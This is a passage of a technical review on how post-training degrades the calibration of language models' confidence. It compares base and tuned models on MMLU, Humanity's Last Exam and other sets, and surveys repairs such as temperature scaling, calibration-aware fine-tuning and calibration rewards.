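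The evidence is weakest for PPO, the method named on OpenAI's plot. Zhu and colleagues found almost no effect, and Mukobi and colleagues found a small one. Both used a 7-billion-parameter model, and the training was probably very light, at least in Zhu's study. Reward-based training is still the more likely cause of most of GPT-4's loss of calibration, because the theory predicts such a loss and the results for DPO and GRPO fit. But these experiments don't show how much of the rise in calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074 occurred before OpenAI started PPO.

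## Whether later models show the same drop

Some developers release both a base model and the assistant they made from it, so anyone can repeat OpenAI's comparison on that pair. Most pairs researchers have tested show a drop like GPT-4's. For the leading closed models, only the developers can make the comparison, and few if any have published one since 2023.

### Llama 2

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) was an early repeat, comparing the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA in their own words. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence.

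Meta's chat model was generally worse calibrated than its base model. The chat model's ECE was 0.15 on TriviaQA, 0.27 on SciQ and 0.41 on TruthfulQA. GPT-4, which Tian and colleagues could test only as an assistant, had an ECE of 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45 on the same sets. ECE varied far more between question sets than between the two assistants, so GPT-4's ECE on MMLU is a poor guide to its calibration on other questions. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to RLHF, but Meta's chat model had also gone through SFT, so their comparison covers all of post-training, as OpenAI's does.

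Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B in *Mapping from Meaning*. They drew 12 answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and tested whether the model was right more often when its answers differed less. The paper calls this calibration, but its measure, AUROC, captures discrimination. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it was 0.778 for the base model and 0.681 for the chat model.

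So post-training may also damage the ranking of answers, which OpenAI's plots could not show. But sampling probably exaggerates the damage. If a chat model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.97 and its answer to another 0.999, each answer will usually come up in all 12 samples. The method then treats the two answers as equally certain, even though the model's probabilities still rank them.

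The chat model was also more sensitive to wording. When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question, the base model's AUROC hardly changed, but the chat model's rose to 0.836 and 0.731, closing about half of the gap.

### Six newer pairs on MMLU

The June 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is the closest modern equivalent of OpenAI's test. On MMLU, they tested six pairs of open-weight models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3.

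They tested each assistant twice, once with the same plain-text prompt as the base model and once with the assistant's chat template, the markup for conversations. Both times, they measured confidence by the answer probabilities. With the template, the assistant's reply began with "Answer:".

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, with template |
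| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

ECE rose in all six pairs. On average, tuning added 0.13 and the template another 0.03. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest total rise, from 0.057 to 0.109, and Gemma 3 4B the largest, from 0.062 to 0.421. Accuracy also rose in every pair, by nearly five points on average, so a drop in accuracy does not explain the models' overconfidence.

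OpenAI never specified its prompt, so some of GPT-4's rise in calibration error may have come from the format. In these six pairs, the template accounts for about a sixth of the average rise. Most of the rise occurred even when the assistant received exactly the same text as the base model.

### How the six pairs compare with GPT-4

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their figures as all-options ECEs, but the figures for the assistants are too high for that. A model that always gives its chosen letter a probability of 1 has an all-options ECE of half its error rate. For Gemma 3 4B with the template, that limit would be 0.21, and the printed figure is twice as high. The other five assistants also exceed their limits. The figures are probably top-answer ECEs, for which the limit is the whole error rate, or 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

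On that reading, an overconfident assistant's average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. With the template, this comes to 86% and 90% for the two Llama models and between 97% and 100% for the four Qwen and Gemma models. Because those four were all close to maximum confidence, their ECE depended almost entirely on their accuracy. Gemma 3 27B has a much lower ECE than Gemma 3 4B because it answers more questions correctly, not because it is less confident.

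GPT-4's loss of calibration was not unusually large, whether OpenAI's ECE of 0.074 is a top-answer ECE or an all-options ECE. If it is a top-answer ECE, GPT-4's rise of 0.067 was smaller than the rise in five of the six pairs. If it is an all-options ECE, the equivalent top-answer figures are up to about 0.014 before post-training and 0.15 after it, a rise close to the average of the six pairs.

The lowest ECE among the six base models is 0.040, for Qwen3 30B, well above GPT-4's 0.007. But the sample was probably too small to detect calibration as good as GPT-4's. Of the 18 accuracies the study reports for these tests, 15 match a multiple of 1/285 to the last printed digit. This suggests a sample of 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a top-answer ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance.

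Five of the six base models may therefore be about as well calibrated as GPT-4's base model was. Only Gemma 3 27B was clearly worse. In most of the pairs, chance can't explain the rise after tuning, but it could explain much of the small rise in Llama 3.1 70B.

### Ownership bias

The same researchers also asked the models about each answer option separately. Besides stated percentages and phrases, they used P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. The table shows the average ECE of the six pairs.

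| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The base model was better calibrated than the assistant with its template on all three measures in all six pairs. These figures can be much higher than those for answer letters because the four ratings don't have to sum to 1. A model that was certain of every option would have an ECE of 0.75.

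Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. To test this, they placed the same answer to the same question either in the user's message or in the assistant's previous reply, then asked the assistant how confident it was that the answer was correct. They did this for all four answer options, so the assistant's supposed reply was usually one it would not have given.

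Average confidence was higher for answers attributed to the assistant, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. These are nearly the same result, because three of the four options are wrong, so anything that raises confidence in every option also raises ECE. In the most striking cases, the models had almost no confidence in a wrong answer when the user proposed it, but up to 60% when it appeared as the assistant's own.

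The researchers call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users, would instead raise confidence in the user's answers. They suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had reason to give. This inference is sensible in normal use, since a model rarely writes an answer to which it assigns a low probability, but it fails when someone else has inserted the answer.

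The bias also appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without answer options. GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, had the same bias. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, its average confidence was 8 points higher with P(True), 11 with percentages and 22 with phrases.

Ownership bias can't directly explain the GPT-4 plots, because OpenAI measured the probabilities of the letters before the model had given any answer. It is unclear whether the bias explains the effect of the chat template. The template raised ECE for answer letters in every pair but lowered the ECE of P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen models.

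### Exceptions among assistants and reasoning models

Another replication had less uniform results. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, aimed to extend OpenAI's analysis to open-weight models from several developers. They used the probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters on MMLU and three other multiple-choice sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), a version of GSM8K with answer options, and GPQA (graduate-level science).

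Post-training raised ECE in most model families. Many assistants put nearly all their probability on one letter whatever the question. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and note that such a model's ECE mostly reflects its accuracy, as it apparently did for the Qwen and Gemma assistants on MMLU. ECE was also much higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU, so testing on MMLU alone may understate the problem.

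Mistral's assistants were the exception. Their base models can't be the whole reason, because the Apple researchers found significant miscalibration in a version of Mistral-7B after SFT and DPO. The post-training method probably matters more than the base model, but Mistral has not disclosed its method, and the Apple study used an older Mistral model and free-text answers.

Models that reason before answering fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters were as extreme as those of ordinary assistants. Qwen3's reasoning version and the DeepSeek-R1 models considered several options at greater length, and their calibration was about as good as that of the base models, or better.

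The Qwen3 result is surprising, since Yaldiz and colleagues found that smaller Qwen3 models were nearly certain of their final letter after reasoning. The two studies used different versions of Qwen3 and different questions, which may explain the disagreement. The DeepSeek models in the test were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned, without reinforcement learning, to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model. Their good calibration is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning preserves calibration.

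Results for a single pair of base and post-trained models can also depend on the prompt. Müller and colleagues excluded the base version of Gemma 3 27B because it gave the answer letters almost no probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a different prompt and did not have this problem with the same model, which answered 73% of their questions correctly.

### What developers report about newer models

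Calibration plots like OpenAI's two did not become common in model reports. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3. The documents for each family gave dozens of test results but no calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review also doesn't cover other system cards, including later ones.

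Developers publish some measurements related to calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), for example, reports the model's accuracy (0.78) and hallucination rate (0.19) on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Neither number measures the model's confidence, so a model that was unsure of its wrong answers could score the same as one that was certain of them.

The missing figures matter less for Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, because their developers released base versions and outsiders have measured the drop themselves. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't released the base versions needed for comparison.

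Token probabilities are also harder to get from closed models. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had to estimate them from repeated samples because they were unavailable for many such models. Sampling is a crude substitute, since ten answers can only give confidence in steps of 10 percentage points. Access varies, though, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported P(True) for GPT-5.2.

Even with full access to the probabilities, an outsider would have to decide when to measure them. Many recent models reason before answering, which makes the probability of the final letter a poor measure of confidence. Forcing the model to answer with a letter immediately would be closer to OpenAI's test, but it would put the model in an unusual situation.

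MMLU has also become too easy to show much about calibration. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the leaderboard page for a much harder test, reports that leading models now match or exceed human performance on MMLU. Because high accuracy limits ECE, a newer model could have a lower ECE than GPT-4 even if it assigned full confidence to every wrong answer.

### Stated confidence on SimpleQA

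When token probabilities aren't available, researchers usually ask the model how sure it is. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) did this for GPT-4o, o1-preview and the smaller "mini" version of each, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The models were prompted to give a best guess and their confidence in it as a percentage.

Answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, but the paper concludes that there was "a lot of room to improve" calibration. The two larger models were better calibrated than their mini versions.

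OpenAI's researchers also asked the same questions repeatedly and compared the frequency of answers with their accuracy. The larger models were again better calibrated. This measure is closer to the one in the GPT-4 plots than stated confidence is, because an answer's frequency estimates the probability the model assigns to it. But the researchers tested only finished assistants, all from 2024, so the results can't show what post-training changed.

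### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

More recent figures come from Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The final version has 2,500 difficult questions written by subject experts. Models answer each question and give a confidence from 0% to 100%.

The calibration error is a root-mean-square (RMS) version of ECE. It squares the gap in each bin, takes the weighted average and then the square root. This gives large gaps more weight, and the result is at least as high as ECE with the same bins. Scale AI reported that when the exam was first published, models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%.

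The next table shows some of Scale AI's results as of 18 February 2026, taken from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which is the highest average confidence the model could have stated, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the RMS calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
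| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

The strongest models have much lower calibration errors than the models at the exam's launch, but much of the improvement probably comes from higher accuracy. GPT-5 Pro's calibration error is 31 points lower than Nova Pro's, and its accuracy is 27 points higher, so their average confidence may have been almost the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has one of the lowest errors in the table, but it could still have been the most confident model.

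Accuracy doesn't explain every difference in calibration error between models. In August 2025, Scale AI's leaderboard included a model with 20% accuracy and a calibration error of 34, so its average stated confidence was at most 54%. Other models with similar accuracy had errors around 70.

### How the questions affect the error

The exam's organisers chose questions in a way that makes models look overconfident. Contributors submitted over 70,000 questions, and about 13,000 reached human review. A question with an exact answer reached review only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance.

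Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers a large pool of questions with 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right. If the organisers keep only the questions it got wrong, its accuracy falls to zero while its confidence stays at 70%, so its calibration error is 70 points even though the model hasn't changed. This effect should be strongest for the models used to filter the questions and weaker for later models that make different mistakes.

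*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that calibration depends on the confidence measure and the set of questions as well as the model.

Wrong answers in the official key also raise the measured error. According to Wikipedia, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. *HLE-Verified* (2026) retested several models after a systematic revision of the exam. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the full set rose from 40% to 48%, and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49.

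On the revised questions alone, its accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45. The sum of the two hardly changed, so the model was probably as confident as before. Much of its apparent overconfidence on these questions came from flaws in the exam.

The same models can do well on other questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models and a human. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% of the questions right. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about level with the human's 0.105. Five of the models scored above 0.1875, which is worse than guessing among four options and claiming 25% confidence each time. On questions nobody could know the answer to, the best models were slightly underconfident.

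Models can still be extremely overconfident on much harder problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis with the results. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.71, so they were of some use for choosing which conjectures to try.

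### Why these scores can't confirm or refute the GPT-4 result

The benchmark results for closed models come from finished assistants, so they can't show whether post-training made calibration worse. The base models may already have had a high error. In the six open-weight pairs, the average ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.39 before post-training to 0.61 after it, so nearly two thirds of the assistants' error was already present in the base models.

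A low calibration error for stated confidence also would not rule out a drop in the calibration of answer probabilities. An assistant trained to write "A, 80%" can state its confidence accurately while giving the letter A a probability close to 1. It would do well on the calibration tests in SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but its plot of answer probabilities would look worse than GPT-4's.

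## Recovering calibrated confidence after post-training

Suppose a base model gets 70% of law questions and 90% of biology questions right, and its confidence matches its accuracy in both subjects. After post-training, it might give 0.95 to its law answers and 0.99 to its biology answers. Both values are too high, but someone with enough graded answers could work out that 0.95 means 70% and 0.99 means 90%. The model might instead give 0.97 to every answer in both subjects, and then no conversion of its confidence could recover the difference between law and biology.

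Post-training can distort the scale of a model's stated confidence, or it can destroy the model's information about its own accuracy. These can't be distinguished by ECE alone, since a model that gives every answer the same confidence can have an ECE of 0. A repair recovers useful information only if the repaired confidence also tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### One temperature for every question

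In July 2022, eight months before OpenAI published the GPT-4 plots, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested an assistant trained with RLHF from base models they had found to be well calibrated. The assistant's calibration looked very poor. This did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They then tried a simple repair, dividing the assistant's logits by a temperature of 2.5, which largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations.

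The result is more convincing because the same temperature worked on all three tests. A temperature fitted separately to each test could match average confidence to average accuracy no matter how post-training had changed the model. That one value worked for all of them suggests that RLHF had stretched the logits by a similar factor on every test. Kadavath and colleagues also pointed to earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models had scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

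In terms of probabilities, a temperature $T$ replaces each $p_i$ with

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In the running example, a temperature of about 2.35 turns the sharpened copy's 0.97 and 0.01 back into 0.70 and 0.10.

With a KL penalty, the best distribution under reward training adds $r_i/\beta$ to the logit of option $i$, while a change of temperature multiplies all the logits by the same number. One temperature therefore might not work for many questions at once. The two changes would be identical if the reward $r_i$ were proportional to the logarithm of the base model's probability. A reward equal to the option's chance of being right isn't proportional to that logarithm, but the difference turns out to be small. The next table shows the four invented questions from the discussion of uneven bins, with $\beta$ at 0.23 and all their logits divided by 2.35.

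| Base probabilities | After reward training | After temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.24, 0.24, 0.16 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.21 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.28, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.39, 0.29, 0.20, 0.12 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.76, 0.19, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.49, 0.27, 0.12, 0.12 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.18, 0.11, 0.11 |

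Every probability ends up within 0.03 of its original value. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature could not fix. Intensity alone does little harm in this idealised setting. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a temperature of about 7.2 still brings every probability back to within 0.05 of its original value. A reward that depends on something other than the chance of being right is the greater danger.

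Later attempts were less successful. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, fitted a temperature to each of four open-weight assistants using exam questions with known answers. This reduced the average top-answer ECE from 0.174 to 0.080, leaving a little under half of the error.

### Questions that need different temperatures

A single temperature cannot restore calibration if post-training distorts the model's confidence more on some questions than on others. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on each half of a set of questions, and post-training raises its confidence from 0.70 to 0.97 on one half but leaves it at 0.70 on the other. A temperature of 2.35 returns confidence on the first half to 0.70 but lowers it to 0.43 on the second, so the ECE is about as high as it was before the temperature was applied.

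A temperature also can't change which answer the model gives the highest probability. If a model gives a probability of 0.97 to a popular misconception on four-option questions, and such answers are right only 10% of the time, even an infinite temperature lowers its confidence only to 0.25. This may be why temperature scaling worked poorly for Tian and colleagues on TruthfulQA. They fitted a temperature to the answer frequencies of five assistants, and ECE fell from 0.41–0.45 to 0.30–0.37. Part of the remaining error may also come from sampling. When all ten sampled answers agree, the other answers have a frequency of zero, which no temperature can change.

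In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) add a layer to an assistant to predict a separate temperature for each token. The layer's input is the assistant's last hidden state, the vector from which the assistant computes its logits. The assistant's weights and the ranking of possible next tokens don't change.

The extra layer is trained on ordinary instructions and responses, not on exam questions. The loss favours high confidence where the assistant's most likely token matches the one in the data, and equal probabilities for all tokens where it doesn't. The next table shows the results on MMLU.

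| Assistant | Accuracy | ECE, original | ECE, one temperature | ECE, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.4% | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 53.2% | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 57.1% | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |

The adaptive method roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) that remained after ordinary temperature scaling, without changing accuracy. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the ECE of Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.507 to 0.197, while a single temperature lowered it only to 0.492. It helped Qwen 7B Chat much less on TriviaQA, lowering ECE from 0.272 to 0.254.

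The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single temperature. Xie, Chen and colleagues fitted it to all the tokens in the instruction data, few of which are answers to factual questions, so a temperature fitted to answer letters would probably have done better. The adaptive results also depend on the weight given to the part of the loss that favours equal probabilities. Raising that weight from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113, but the highest weight began to hurt results on TriviaQA. Some of the improvement therefore comes from setting a suitable overall level of confidence rather than from identifying which questions need less of it.

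### Asking for a percentage

Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer frequencies for five RLHF assistants, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. They used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to judge whether an answer matched the correct one.

In the simplest version, the assistant gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. In another, it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the one with the highest probability. The table shows the average ECE over the three question sets.

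| Assistant | Frequency in ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

Stated confidence with four guesses was better calibrated for every assistant, and it cut the ECE by at least half for three of them. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where considering alternatives reduces people's overconfidence. Asking the assistant to reason step by step before stating its confidence did not help.

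Answer frequencies were a less reliable measure of confidence for the two Claude models because of their sampling settings. The researchers used each company's defaults, which for Claude restricted sampling to the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. A model that gave its first choice a probability of 0.70 could then produce the same answer all ten times, so its frequencies would look overconfident even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

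Tian and colleagues also measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. They calculated accuracy on the questions where an assistant was most confident and averaged it over all possible cut-offs. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.950 on TriviaQA and 0.820 on SciQ with answer frequencies, and 0.959 and 0.815 with four stated guesses. Claude 1 and Llama 2 scored clearly lower on both sets with stated confidence than with answer frequencies. Asking brought a large gain only on TruthfulQA, from 0.462 to 0.619 for GPT-4. On ordinary factual questions, then, asking mostly brought the assistants' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, without better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

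Xiong, Hu and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 on tasks that included arithmetic, commonsense questions and professional law. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but their accuracy was much lower. Xiong and colleagues suggest the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence.

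Better prompts reduced the ECE considerably in their tests, but the models' confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. In one comparison, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522, hardly better than chance, while methods that used token probabilities reached 0.605. Tian's results may have been more favourable largely because the questions were different, since in both studies a good prompt improved the scale of the confidence scores more than their ranking of the answers.

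Later models provide stronger evidence against relying on stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The trained model got 63% of its answers right, and its stated confidence had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

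The probabilities of the words in its answers had almost the same ECE, 0.36, but an AUROC of 0.72. The probabilities still helped rank correct answers above wrong ones, while the stated percentages did not. For the six assistants tested on MMLU, the probabilities of the answer letters were better calibrated than the stated percentages, though the assistants rated each option separately when stating them. So Tian's finding that assistants' stated confidence is more accurate than their probabilities does not hold for post-trained models in general. Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to state less than full confidence.

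### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* by choosing the temperature that brings the assistant's probabilities closest to a base model's on a set of unlabelled questions.

Applying this to every question makes the assistant underconfident. Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.20 and the other two options 0.10 each, while the assistant gives B 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Any finite temperature leaves the assistant's probability for B above 0.25, so the closest match to the base model is an infinite temperature, which gives all four options 0.25. A few such questions can make the shared temperature much too high.

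Luo and colleagues therefore use only questions on which both models choose the same answer. On MMLU, their method lowered the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086 without changing its accuracy. Ordinary temperature scaling with known answers reached 0.098.

An answer is more likely to be right when both models give it, so a base model that is calibrated over all questions will tend to be underconfident on those where the assistant agrees with it. The assistant may still be overconfident on the remaining questions. These errors can offset each other when the two groups are combined, so ECE can be low even if the temperature suits neither group.

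The method also worked with a base model from another developer. When the base version of Gemma 3 12B was used as the standard, GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070. This makes the method useful for closed models whose developers release token probabilities but no base version. Gemma provides only a rough estimate of how confident a model should be on such questions, and can't restore the information GPT-4o lost about its own errors, but the estimate is enough to choose the one number the method needs.

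### Retraining on questions with known answers

Xiao and colleagues changed the assistant's weights. They attribute its overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model trained on pairs of responses favours the preferred one more strongly than people do. They argue that the same effect carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right.

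To restore calibration, they use calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which is supervised fine-tuning with log loss on the correct answer letters for 3,000 questions from MMLU and two other datasets. A second version, regularised CFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. They sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence and measure the accuracy in each bin, and the penalty pulls the model's top probability towards that accuracy.

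They tested both versions on new questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They reported top-answer ECE and class-wise ECE, which covers all four answer letters and so is closer to OpenAI's plots. The figures are averages over Vicuna-7B and three assistants trained with DPO.

| Repair | Top-answer ECE | Class-wise ECE | Accuracy | Top-answer ECE, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
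| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.174 | 0.093 | 57.8% | 0.118 | 68.1% |
| One temperature | 0.080 | 0.039 | 57.8% | 0.076 | 68.1% |
| CFT | 0.045 | 0.067 | 60.0% | 0.042 | 72.8% |
| Regularised CFT | 0.083 | 0.073 | 77.9% | 0.075 | 72.2% |

CFT did not reduce accuracy or noticeably harm the assistants' conversation. A GPT-4 judge preferred the retrained assistant's responses to the original's between 46% and 62% of the time. CFT had the lowest top-answer ECE, and the benefit carried over to ARC. However, a single temperature gave a lower class-wise ECE than CFT for all four models on the datasets used for training.

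Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off between their two versions with a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold, in the calibratable regime, can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it, in the non-calibratable regime, will always have some miscalibration. They place the original assistants below the threshold and the models after regularised CFT above it.

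A model that is right on 83% of questions and gives every chosen answer a probability of 0.83 has an ECE of zero, so the threshold can't be a strict mathematical limit on top-answer ECE. The trade-off is better understood as a description of what fine-tuning tends to produce, and Xiao and colleagues leave open where the threshold lies. Most of the 20-point rise in accuracy with regularised CFT was apparently specific to the training datasets, since accuracy on ARC was no higher than with plain CFT.

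Their choice of models probably makes the problem look more uniform than it is. They chose assistants with notably poor calibration and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B assistant, partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests.

### Putting calibration into the reward

The method of Damani and colleagues, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), tries to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. The model reasons, answers, considers how uncertain it is and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

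$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The second part is the Brier score of that one answer. Because the Brier score is proper, the expected reward for an answer with a chance $p$ of being right is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing its likeliest answer and stating its true confidence. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 20% chance earns 0.04.

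Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier part alone, the model could earn the maximum of 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, while the 80% answer would earn −0.16. Replacing the Brier score with log loss causes the same problem, because log loss has no upper limit. An honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

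Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, often after removing one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets. The table covers stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
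| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, though accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with RLVR. It also made the model's confidence much better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures and what the reward-model fixes by Leng and colleagues hardly changed. Responses were 249 tokens long instead of 92. Without the written discussion of uncertainty, they were 113 tokens long and the ECE was still only 0.09.

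After training on mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy 0.2 points below RLVR. Adding a short SFT stage beforehand, using uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, lowered ECE further to 0.08. But it also reduced accuracy on other kinds of questions to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues at Cohere (2026) asked the model for its confidence before and after reasoning. If the model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, the reward favours an initial confidence of 5/8 in every attempt. The final confidence should approach 1 in the five correct attempts and 0 in the three wrong ones, because by then the model can examine its solution. The researchers also trained models with RLVR and RLCR on the same mathematics problems. All the confidence figures in the table are for the final confidence.

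| Training | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLVR | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.6 in the larger one. Its advantage over RLCR was large only in the smaller model. Finlay and colleagues used ECE and AUROC on these same test questions to choose which version of each model to report, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

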